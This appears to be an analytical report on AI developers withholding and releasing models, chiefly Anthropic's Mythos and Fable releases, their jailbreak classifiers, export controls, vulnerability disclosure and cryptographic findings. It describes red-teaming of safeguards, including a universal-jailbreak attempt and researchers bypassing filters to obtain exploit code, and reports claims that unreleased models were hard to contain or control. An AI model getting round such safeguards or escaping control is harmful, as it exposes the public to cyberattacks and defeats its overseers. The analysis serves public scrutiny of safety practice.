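Anthropic may also have changed what it required. On 2 June it wrote that the challenge was to make safeguards "both strong and precise enough" to stop attackers without obstructing legitimate work. A week later it admitted that the safeguards it was launching were "stricter than would be ideal" and would sometimes block harmless requests. It may have decided to launch once the safeguards were strong enough, even though they were not yet precise. That would be defensible, since annoying honest users is less harmful than helping criminals. It would also fit the condition Anthropic set in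 April, which was only that safeguards block dangerous outputs. But this is an inference, and Anthropic has not given it as the explanation.

### What Anthropic released

On 9 June, Anthropic launched two products built on the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to everyone and gave the Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, to replace Mythos Preview. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. It never released Mythos Preview to the public, so in a literal sense it kept to that part of its April announcement.

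Fable 5's main protection is a set of classifiers. When they detect an attempted jailbreak or a request about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation, they stop Fable 5 from answering. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no such substitution.

Anthropic made the filter for biology and chemistry very broad, so for the time being Fable 5 would pass most requests in these sciences to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models that had not been trained for the task predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised models did. This skill is useful for gene therapy but might also help someone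 design a dangerous virus.

The distillation filter protects Anthropic's business as well as the public. Anthropic argued that competitors could copy Fable 5's abilities and release them without safeguards, which is a real possibility. But Anthropic would have wanted to stop competitors from copying its most expensive public model even if the model had been harmless.

On one benchmark of complete attacks, cited by Epoch AI, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6% of runs and Mythos 5 in 36.7%. Axios was therefore a little too reassuring when it wrote that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Passing a request to Opus 4.8 removes the extra danger that Fable 5 would bring, but leaves the danger of Opus 4.8 itself, which was already on sale and has its own safeguards.

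### How well the safeguards held

Before the launch, Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could break the classifiers. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, these outsiders found no universal jailbreak. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of the requests. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that kept trying for 400 turns. Fable 5 resisted it better than the company's earlier public models did, although the tasks in this test were mostly simple.

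Anthropic reported in its announcement that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in only a short time with the system. Anthropic wrote that it probably couldn't prevent all universal jailbreaks, and that it aimed to make them so slow and expensive that it could notice and stop an attacker before the method spread. To help do this, it began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. The company later said that this policy had hurt its relations with customers.

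These results are much better than those for GPT-5.5, although nobody ran the same test on both. They also show what Anthropic meant by a sufficient safeguard. In April the company spoke of blocking the most dangerous outputs, but in June it relied on several imperfect defences together and expected some attacks to get through the first. Readers who took the April condition to mean near-certain blocking would say Anthropic had not met it, though a security engineer would probably have read it less strictly, since no filter for a system this complicated is perfect.

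The release was a partial reversal. Most people could now use the model to program, analyse documents and work on long projects, but Anthropic continued to withhold its ability to attack computer systems, the main reason it had given for withholding Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had invented the danger, it would have had little reason to block requests for help with such attacks, particularly when the filters also frustrated paying customers.

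### The export-control order

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. It could do this only because it had not published their weights. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced models.

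Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. By its account, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, had written code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that the ability on display was "widely available from other models", including GPT-5.5, and that defenders used it every day. It later tested this claim and reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. It also reported that all eight models it tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though it says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

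The argument is consistent with what Anthropic had said in April. Mythos-class models can be unusually dangerous even if one output from Fable 5 was ordinary, and safeguards that miss something minor may still block something serious. But the government's worry was also reasonable, since researchers had found a gap in the safeguards within days, and at first the government could not know whether a larger gap would follow.

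In the same reply, Anthropic defended the whole release with a new argument, that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". This marginal-risk standard is easier to meet than the one in the April condition, because AISI had needed only six hours to break the safeguards of one of those existing models. OpenAI had written conditions for such comparisons into its framework before using them, whereas Anthropic introduced its comparison after the release, under pressure from the government.

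### The return on 1 July

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

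Anthropic used the episode to explain that it sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, which gives it a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past a filter then reaches only things that would have done little damage. Anthropic said that all the jailbreaks reported so far were of this minor kind. It also began drafting a common scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would consider how much the attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the method unlocks, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

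Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. In its 12 June reply, it had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and that this order had not followed such a process. The lifting of the controls does not show who was right, because the government may have decided either that its concern was mistaken or that the new classifier had dealt with it.

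### Access to the 5.2 models

Anthropic kept the two-part arrangement in later versions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again the same underlying model, with safeguards limiting what Fable 5.2 will do in risky areas. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2. Security teams and life scientists apply through separate verification programmes, whereas in the spring Anthropic selected the partners itself. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

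By then some of Anthropic's ordinary models had similar abilities. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a benchmark of complete cyberattacks, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Security teams must also apply to use the advanced cyber capabilities of Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic has thus switched from withholding whole models with Mythos-level hacking skill to restricting that skill in each model that has it.

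### Weighing the critics

Gary Marcus's argument about "scare, hype, release" relies on the order of events, and he is right that the warning was good for business. But the model released in June would not do what the company had warned about unless a user jailbroke it, and organisations still have to apply for the version that will. His description would better fit a company that released everything it had warned about.

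The planned share sale would give Anthropic a more specific motive for acting as he suspects. Nolan reports that Anthropic confidentially filed papers for a public offering just over a week before it launched Fable 5. Investors would value Anthropic more highly if it could sell its best model, and it charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8. This could explain why it launched with filters it considered too broad instead of waiting to refine them. Penn said the company wanted to make the model available safely "as soon as we could".

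A company preparing to sell shares also has a lot to lose from a cyberattack traced to its newest product. The statement of 2 June, made at about the time of the filing, is hard to fit into a commercial plan, and makes Anthropic look more disorganised than calculating. A company planning to reverse its position for profit would have spent that week telling the public that its safeguards were progressing well, as Anthropic had done on 28 May. Anthropic did the opposite, and gave its critics their best quotation.

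Limited computing capacity is a stronger rival explanation for the delay. Mythos Preview was expensive, and if Anthropic could not have served it to millions of people, it would have lost little by withholding it. By June Anthropic had a model of the same class that it could sell for less than half the price, but it was still short of capacity. Subscriptions included Fable 5 only until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to pay extra for it until Anthropic had enough computing power to include it again.

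These facts fit the idea that capacity affected the timing, but a company whose only problem is a shortage can ration access through price and subscription terms. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 in June and could have done the same with Mythos Preview in April. A shortage would not have required it to vet partners or limit them to cybersecurity work. It also would not explain why Anthropic was still restricting Mythos 5.2 in late 2026, when the model sold for a third of the original price. Anthropic did not list capacity among its reasons in April, so if capacity mattered then, the company's explanation was incomplete.

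The best defence of Anthropic is that it stated a condition in April, worked to meet it, let outsiders attack the result, and released the model when it judged the condition met. No earlier case in which a developer withheld a model and then released it followed such a clear sequence. The weakness of this defence is that Anthropic itself decided whether the condition was met. In April it could have said how many hours of expert attack the safeguards had to survive, or which outside body had to approve them. Outsiders could then have checked on 9 June whether the safeguards had passed, and the statement of 2 June would have mattered much less.

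## Software flaws and cryptographic findings kept secret until they can be fixed

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it also kept back the details of thousands of software flaws that the model had found. Security researchers usually handle such secrets through a process called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately to the people who maintain the software, then publishes the details once they have released a fix or a set period has passed since the report. Everyone expects publication from the start, so it is not evidence that the finder exaggerated the danger.

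The routine works less well for weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption, which AI companies also began finding in 2026. Replacing an encryption method everywhere takes years.

### The 90-day clock

People who find a software flaw typically give its maintainers 90 days to fix it before publishing, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*. They set a limit because secrecy protects users only until an attacker finds the same flaw, and because maintainers without a deadline may put off the repair. But a rigid limit can also leave users exposed. In 2015, Google held to its 90 days and published a flaw that Microsoft had not yet fixed, which led to a dispute between the companies.

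Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 90 days for flaws the company reports before the end of 2026. For flaws reported later, the limit is 30 days if they are rated critical or high and 45 days otherwise. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is 7 days. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the fix.

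Shorter limits make sense if other people will soon find the same flaws. In April the security executive Alex Stamos told Platformer (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*) that open-weight models might need only about six months to catch up at finding bugs. But shorter limits also put more pressure on maintainers, many of them volunteers, who are receiving more reports than ever.

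The time limit starts only when the maintainer hears about the flaw, so a finding still in Anthropic's queue has no deadline.

### How a hash works

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, the technical account that Anthropic published with its April announcement, admitted that some of their claims were hard to verify. Maintainers had not yet fixed more than 99% of the flaws, so Anthropic could describe only a few. For 15 documents that it was keeping secret, it published cryptographic hashes, which let outsiders check later that the documents already existed. The method has four steps:

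1. Anthropic writes a report about a flaw and saves it as a file.
2. It runs the file through SHA-3, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one.
3. It publishes the string and keeps the file. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the report.
4. When the secrecy ends, it publishes the file. Anyone can run the file through SHA-3 and compare the result with the earlier string.

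If the strings match, the file existed in exactly that form when Anthropic published the hash, because nobody knows how to make a different file with the same hash.

A match between a released file and its previously published hash does not show that the flaw was serious, or even real. Carlini and colleagues point out that the files behind their hashes could be empty. A match also does not show that an AI model found the flaw without human help. A dishonest company could publish hashes of a hundred guesses and later reveal only the correct ones.

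Anthropic's public ledger of hashes, which had 7,349 entries by November, offers some protection against that last trick. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash and marks findings that it withdraws, so outsiders can count the hashes it never opened. Each file also records how serious Claude thought the flaw was, so Anthropic cannot quietly change that rating afterwards. The dates on the ledger are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. Anyone who doubts a date needs an independent copy of the page from the time.

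For the April hashes, Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. If a developer doesn't publish a document it has hashed, critics should be suspicious, because a company that had exaggerated its findings would be reluctant to let experts read them. In most of the earlier cases, critics instead became suspicious when a developer released what it had withheld.

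### What became of the flaws

Anthropic's (2026) dashboard covers flaws that any of its Claude models have found in open-source software since November 2025, so it does not show how many Mythos Preview found. By 2 November 2026 the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Six outside security firms hired by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. The confirmed flaws include some that others had already reported and some that the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

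Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, 3,225 of them without outside review. To Anthropic's knowledge, maintainers had fixed 629, about one in eight. The published records include flaws in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSSL and LibreOffice. A fix protects only the users who install it, and the dashboard does not track installations.

Glasswing partners searched their own software separately, and Anthropic said in June that they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Confidentiality agreements limited what partners could share, but Anthropic later relaxed them, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

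Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, examined the ledger in June. His *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found that it showed only 27 fixed flaws and had not changed in nearly three weeks. Anthropic had not revealed ten findings that were past the 90-day limit. The FreeBSD flaw it had featured in April was missing, and in several cases the fix seemed to predate Anthropic's report, which suggests that someone else had found the flaw first. Garrity also thought the policy contradicted itself, since it promised details as soon as a patch appeared but also a 45-day wait after the patch. The two promises are compatible if Anthropic gives defenders limited details first and publishes the rest later, but the policy does not say so clearly.

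Anthropic has since dealt with some of this. The dashboard now lists the FreeBSD flaw and 230 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws. In November, the company lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates.

The backlog has grown, however. In June Anthropic had reported 1,596 of 23,019 candidates (7%), leaving 21,423. By November it had reported 13%, but the number left had risen to 32,879. Many of the remaining candidates will turn out to be duplicates or false alarms, but the rest are flaws that a private company knows about and the maintainers do not. In April the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Platformer, called Anthropic's possession of so many powerful exploits an underrated part of the situation.

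By the time Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, open-source maintainers had fixed very few of the flaws Claude had found, assuming the ledger was even roughly complete. In that case, better defences do not explain the decision to release it.

### Whether the flaws were as serious as Anthropic said

By April, human reviewers had checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of them. By November the comparison covered 1,868 findings, and the rate was 88%. Agreement was weaker in the top severity category.

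| Claude's rating | Findings | Firms agreed | Firms rated it lower | Firms rated it higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) | 132 | None |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) | 35 | 14 |
| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) | 2 | 35 |
| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) | None | 7 |

The firms downgraded nearly half of the flaws that Claude had rated critical, most of them to high. Anthropic's April estimate that it might have found over a thousand more critical flaws was therefore probably too high. Its broader claim about serious flaws looks much better supported, because the firms put 96% of the 1,430 findings that Claude had rated high or critical in one of those two categories.

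The firms work for Anthropic, and Garrity complained that the ledger leaves out the measurements behind each rating, so outsiders cannot check how anyone arrived at it. Maintainers are a more independent check, because false reports waste their time and they have no reason to flatter Anthropic. They had responded to 3,635 reports by November, but the dashboard does not show how often they agreed about severity overall.

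### Finding the same flaws with smaller models

If cheap models can find the same flaws as a withheld model, keeping the details secret protects users for less time, and withholding the model achieves less. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort tested whether cheap models could find two flaws that Anthropic had described in April. Fort works at AISLE, which runs its own AI system for finding flaws and so competes with Anthropic in this area.

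Fort cut out the faulty part of each program, explained what it did, and asked each of eight models, in a single message, to look for security problems. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which cost $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only the larger gpt-oss model worked out the whole problem, while another open model, Kimi K2, worked out part of it.

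The test skipped much of the work because Fort's models received the few relevant lines of code and some hints, whereas Mythos Preview had started with entire programs. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point. Fort himself wrote that the experiment did not show that open models could find and exploit the flaw on their own.

A reader then suggested giving the models the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort ran six models three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs they reported a flaw that was no longer there. Only the larger gpt-oss model was right every time. If a model reports a flaw in both the faulty and the repaired code, its results don't show that it can tell them apart, so the perfect score on the FreeBSD flaw is weaker evidence of the models' ability than it seems. Schneier was too generous when he said in May that the smaller-model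 approach, with more help from the user, was "just as good" as Mythos.

AISLE answered part of the objection with a second experiment, described in *System Over Model*. A simple program used small models to scan whole codebases without any indication of where to look. It repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw and some new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent tester clearbluejar ran the program on about 50 files with two open-weight models. At first both seemed to miss the flaw, but a second run made that result less clear.

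Anthropic can accept most of this without giving up its reason for withholding Mythos Preview. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Fort's models could discuss how an attack might work, but he did not test whether they could build one. His experiments do weaken the case for keeping individual flaws secret for long, since someone else with a cheap model and a good scanning program may find them too.

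### Weaknesses in encryption itself

Some of the flaws from April were in encryption programs, and their maintainers could correct the code. In July Anthropic reported weaknesses in encryption methods themselves. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a future American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The attack reduced the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

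Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. It could publish quickly because nobody was using HAWK yet. It also published an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, but this attack does not threaten the full version. In the same post, Anthropic asked how researchers should react if a model broke something people were already using.

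On 30 November the company published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on results from an internal Claude model. This kind of encryption relies on certain problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions being hard to solve. Governments are adopting it because large enough quantum computers, if engineers can build them, would break older methods. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems and one describes an attack, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

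The attack needs a quantum computer and works on certain problems about structured lattices, whose symmetry allows shorter keys. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, so the attacker's work grows with key size much more slowly than the exponential rate cryptographers want. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic showed the results to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, before publishing them.

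The panel's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards for exchanging keys and signing messages. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to keep moving to these standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets them, said in its 3 December *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

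Some security experts criticised the announcement, noting that useful quantum computers were still years away. Anthropic had already said that the results had no practical consequences for today's systems and only lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Publishing was reasonable because no attacker has a quantum computer that could run the attack. Anthropic also supplied proofs that a computer can check. These are much stronger evidence than a hash because they show that the mathematics is correct.

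### The unpublished discoveries

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The three bodies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged organisations to switch to the new standards faster. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies joined the call. Britain's cybersecurity agency said the discoveries were separate from Anthropic's lattice papers, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

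The NSA did not name the companies. *OpenAI, Anthropic and six other firms back faster encryption upgrades* (2026), an AI-assisted news digest, cites The Decoder as reporting that the Financial Times traced the warnings to private findings at OpenAI and Anthropic. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and could not give all the details "yet".

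That word is the closest thing to a promise of publication. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which eight companies signed, supports the government's advice in two sentences and does not mention the discoveries. Nobody has publicly named a date or condition for release.

*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects several attempts by outsiders to work out what the discoveries are. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet's traffic, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the officials mentioned no progress in building quantum ones. Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him the same about P-256, one of these curves, but he considered some public reactions panicked.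 Prince advised people to assume that RSA, another common method, was affected too, whereas the NSA's guidance allows larger RSA keys as a stopgap. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "broken". Cryptographers call a method broken when someone finds an attack that takes less work than its designers promised, even if the attack is impractical. The best public attack on a 256-bit curve needs about 2¹²⁸ steps. A new attack needing 2¹⁰⁰ steps would count as a break, but nobody could carry it out. A government or a large company could probably carry out one needing 2⁷⁰.

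When officials warn people to abandon an encryption method, they have to indicate which one, and that tells other researchers where to look. According to Schneier, OpenAI has told its researchers to stop working on cryptography. He expects this to help for only a few months, until open models catch up.

The warning seems unlikely to be a pretext. OpenAI and Anthropic benefit from looking powerful, but the NSA, its British counterpart and several of the companies' competitors have supported the warning. The NSA also breaks codes, so it would have a reason to keep quiet about an attack that worked. These organizations could still be wrong about the size of the danger, and outsiders cannot check.

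### What a later publication would need to show

Secrecy about a software flaw can end soon after the patch. For this cryptographic attack, the repair is a migration to quantum-resistant encryption, which a presidential order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. Even after a complete migration, publishing the attack could expose encrypted messages that the NSA says adversaries are already storing to read later. No update can protect those messages. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) suggests that readiness now depends on being able to change algorithms quickly. Organisations that can do this would also shorten any future period of secrecy.

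If the companies publish, readers will need to know which methods and key lengths the attack affects, how much computation it takes, and whether it runs on ordinary computers. These facts would show whether the officials were right that the matter was urgent but posed no immediate threat. Independent cryptographers would have to confirm the attack, through a computer-checked proof or by breaking a shorter key. Readers would also need evidence that the companies had the attack by 2 December, since one discovered afterwards could not justify the warning. The companies could have proved this by publishing a hash of their findings at the time.

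The companies could offer stronger evidence before they publish. Cloudflare explained that Google found a much better quantum method for breaking elliptic curves and kept it secret, but released a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing why. The proof showed that Google had the method, whereas a hash would have shown only that a file existed. The joint statement of 2 December included neither a hash nor a zero-knowledge proof.

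Finally, the companies would have to explain the timing. If most important systems had switched by then, publication would be consistent with a sincere warning about a danger that had since faded. If few had switched but someone else had found the same attack, secrecy would no longer protect much, and the remaining users could at least learn from the publication exactly what to replace. If neither had happened, the companies would be either exposing people to a danger they had called serious or admitting that it had never been as serious as they said.

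## How to tell a faded hazard from a pretext

If the companies behind the unpublished cryptographic discoveries ever release them, outsiders will have to decide whether the danger has passed or was never the real reason for withholding them. They can compare the release with the earlier cases.

| What the developer withheld | Release condition stated in advance | What changed that bears on the hazard | Did it release the same thing? | What it gained by releasing | Did its reason stay consistent, also towards rivals? | Did outsiders confirm the hazard? | Did the harm come? |
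|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | Others published similar models; OpenAI found little misuse | Yes | Goodwill, but no sales | Yes | Partly | Later, with better models |
| DALL-E 2 | Guardrails, no standard | Better filters; Stable Diffusion | Access only, with filters | Paying users | Less so on real faces | Yes | Yes, mostly with others' models |
| Imagen | Further safeguards, no standard | Tight limits on subjects | Small demo only | Little | Yes | Yes, for bias | Yes, in others' products |
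| LaMDA | High standards, no scores | More testing, no published gain in accuracy | Smaller version, as Bard | Defence of its search business | No, Google lowered a standard | Yes | False answers, yes; injuries unknown |
| The first Claude | No public claim at the time | OpenAI started the race | Unclear | Customers and investors | Yes, until Claude 3 | Partly | Yes, through ChatGPT |
| Voice Engine | No | Consent recordings and vetting | Similar ability, for eligible businesses | Business customers | Yes | Yes | Yes, with others' tools |
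| VALL-E 2 | No | Nothing known | Still secret | Nothing | No, Microsoft published VibeVoice | Yes | Unspecified misuse of VibeVoice |
| OpenAI's language-model weights | Tests on a maliciously altered model | Those tests; rivals' open models | No, new models | Customers who wanted open models | Mostly | They reviewed only the method | Unknown |
| OpenAI's reasoning traces | No | Nothing on the safety side | Filtered version | Users who might have left for DeepSeek | Yes, OpenAI named both motives | No | Unknown |
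| Deep research in the API | A policy review, in a sentence OpenAI withdrew | Only OpenAI's own rules | Same model or a close successor | Developers' fees | OpenAI disowned the claim | No | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Strong safeguards, no figure | New safeguards | Same class of model, hacking blocked | Sales, before a share offering | Mostly | Yes | Unknown |
| Software flaws Claude found | Yes, with dates | Patches, for some | Yes, for some | Reputation | Mostly, with some late disclosures | Yes | Unknown |
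| Cryptographic discoveries of 2026 | No | Nothing yet | Still secret | Nothing | Too early to tell | Governments, without details | None known |

Developers rarely release exactly what they withheld. OpenAI did so with GPT-2, Anthropic has done so with details of some flaws, and deep research may be a third example. In other cases the developer added filters, vetted its customers or released a different model. These changes count in the developer's favour only if they reduce the danger. Fable 5 blocks the hacking that Anthropic had warned about, but Bard differed from LaMDA mainly in being smaller, which did not make it more accurate.

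The harm that did occur came mostly through other developers' products. The developers who had withheld their systems were right about the danger, but withholding them prevented little of it. This doesn't show whether they were sincere, because a company can cite a real danger as a pretext. The conditions a developer set for release, and how consistently it acted, are better evidence of sincerity. VALL-E 2 and LaMDA stand out because Microsoft published another voice-copying model a year after withholding VALL-E 2, and Google lowered a standard it had used to justify waiting to release LaMDA.

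The column on gains is almost useless by itself, because nearly every developer benefited from its release and would have done so whether or not its warning was sincere.

### When a rival catches up

A rival's release lowers the marginal risk of releasing a similar model, because people who want to misuse one can already use the rival's. It also makes waiting more expensive, because the developer can lose customers to the rival. Developers therefore have a reason to release whether they were worried about the public or only said they were.

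The timing then reveals little. Suppose a sincere developer has roughly a 60% chance of releasing within six months of a comparable rival, and a developer with a pretext has roughly a 70% chance. The sincere developer's chance is a little lower because some sincere developers will conclude that their own model would still add to the harm. A release within six months then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in favor of pretext, which raises a reader's belief in pretext from 50% to 54%.

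Cases are more useful when the danger and the commercial pressure did not change together. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2, other groups' models had lowered the marginal risk. OpenAI still had no text generator to sell, so it was not protecting sales, though it may have wanted to placate irritated researchers.

DeepSeek's R1 changed only the commercial reasons for hiding reasoning traces, and OpenAI showed more of its traces within weeks. This suggests that competition was the main reason for hiding them.

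OpenAI kept Voice Engine from the public, and gave up customers, while ElevenLabs was selling much the same thing. This suggests that OpenAI's safety concern was sincere, since companies don't usually give up customers for a reason they have invented.

Continued secrecy is evidence of a developer's sincerity only while a danger remains and the developer gives something up by keeping the secret. OpenAI still hasn't published the weights of GPT-3, but they are now so outdated that we can't tell from their secrecy how sincerely OpenAI once feared publishing them.

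Developers may no longer lose revenue by withholding their most advanced models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported a debate over whether the two companies should keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some saw this as a solution, with outsiders getting access through products for business, science or mathematics. A company that did this could still earn money from a model it refused to release, so its refusal would be much weaker evidence of sincerity than OpenAI's refusal to release Voice Engine was.

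Some dangers, such as bad advice from a chatbot or loss of control, also do not shrink when a rival catches up. According to Mills' sources, the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Suppose one such model has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster. A second, independent model with the same chance raises the total to 1.99%, so it adds almost as much risk as the first. The rival's model would therefore be a poor excuse for either company to release its own.

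### Bard and Voice Engine in figures

Google's launch of Bard and OpenAI's handling of Voice Engine are useful to compare because each company had a rival already selling a similar product, but they acted differently. The figures below are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

Within four months of ChatGPT's launch, Google lowered its goal for fairness and released a chatbot that its own reviewers reportedly considered unready. If Google had withheld LaMDA mainly to protect its reputation and its search business, this behaviour was likely, say 70%, because ChatGPT had accustomed the public to chatbots that make things up, and waiting no longer protected search. If Google had withheld LaMDA mainly for its users' sake, the behaviour was much less likely, say 20%. It was still possible, because people with sincere concerns do give way under pressure, and some of Google's staff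 thought warnings and feedback were enough. The first probability is 3.5 times the second, so a reader who began with 50% confidence that Google was mainly protecting itself would end at about 78%.

This does not mean that Google's researchers disbelieved their own measurements. What becomes less likely is that LaMDA's faults decided the matter.

OpenAI did not let the public copy voices with Voice Engine while a competitor let the public do so with its own product. OpenAI later sold the ability only to eligible businesses that supply a recording of the speaker's consent. A company with a pretext would probably not have done this. If it wanted to protect its technology, the competitor had already made that largely pointless, and if it wanted publicity, it already had press coverage in March 2024 and could have started selling in April. A reader might put the chance that such a company would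 behave this way at 15%. A sincere company might do so half the time, since it could also have refused to sell the ability at all or judged its safeguards good enough for everyone. Dividing the first chance by the second gives a ratio of 0.3, which lowers the probability of pretext from 50% to 23%.

The 15% is the least well supported number in the calculation. OpenAI might have worried mostly about lawsuits from people whose voices criminals had copied, and a company afraid of being sued would take much the same precautions as one afraid for the victims. Raising the figure to 30% to account for this changes the result to about 38%.

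Google's timing, lower standard and commercial gain all look suspicious, but they are mostly one piece of evidence, because ChatGPT's success lay behind all three. A reader who applies a ratio of 3.5 separately for each would arrive at 98%, which is far too confident.

### Mixed motives and divided companies

Developers sometimes reveal two motives in one sentence. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had made its filters conservative "to release the model both safely and quickly". Conservative filters served both motives because the company could launch without waiting for better filters or settling for weaker ones.

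A developer may also withhold a model because a government asked it to. In June 2026 OpenAI restricted its new Sol model at the US government's request, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI said that Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold, but it gave uncertainty about what the model could do in combination with other tools as a reason for a phased release. When a company opens a model after such a restriction, the reason may be only that the government approved it, so outsiders learn little about how dangerous the company thought the model was.

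A company's sincerity also can't be tested like one person's, because the people who make its decisions may have different motives. Imagine five executives voting on whether to withhold a model. Two fear that criminals will misuse it, two want to hide its methods from competitors, and one wants to release it. They vote four to one to withhold it and publicly cite the fear of misuse, the reason that sounds best. Then a rival publishes a similar method. The two who were worried about competitors change their votes, and the company releases the model by three votes to two.

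Nobody in this story lied about their own opinion. The two worried executives still think the model is dangerous, but they have just lost a vote. Neither the company's stated reason nor the commercial one had enough votes by itself to withhold the model. Without the commercial votes, the company would have released it from the start. In this case we can say what would have changed the vote, but not whether "the company" was sincere.

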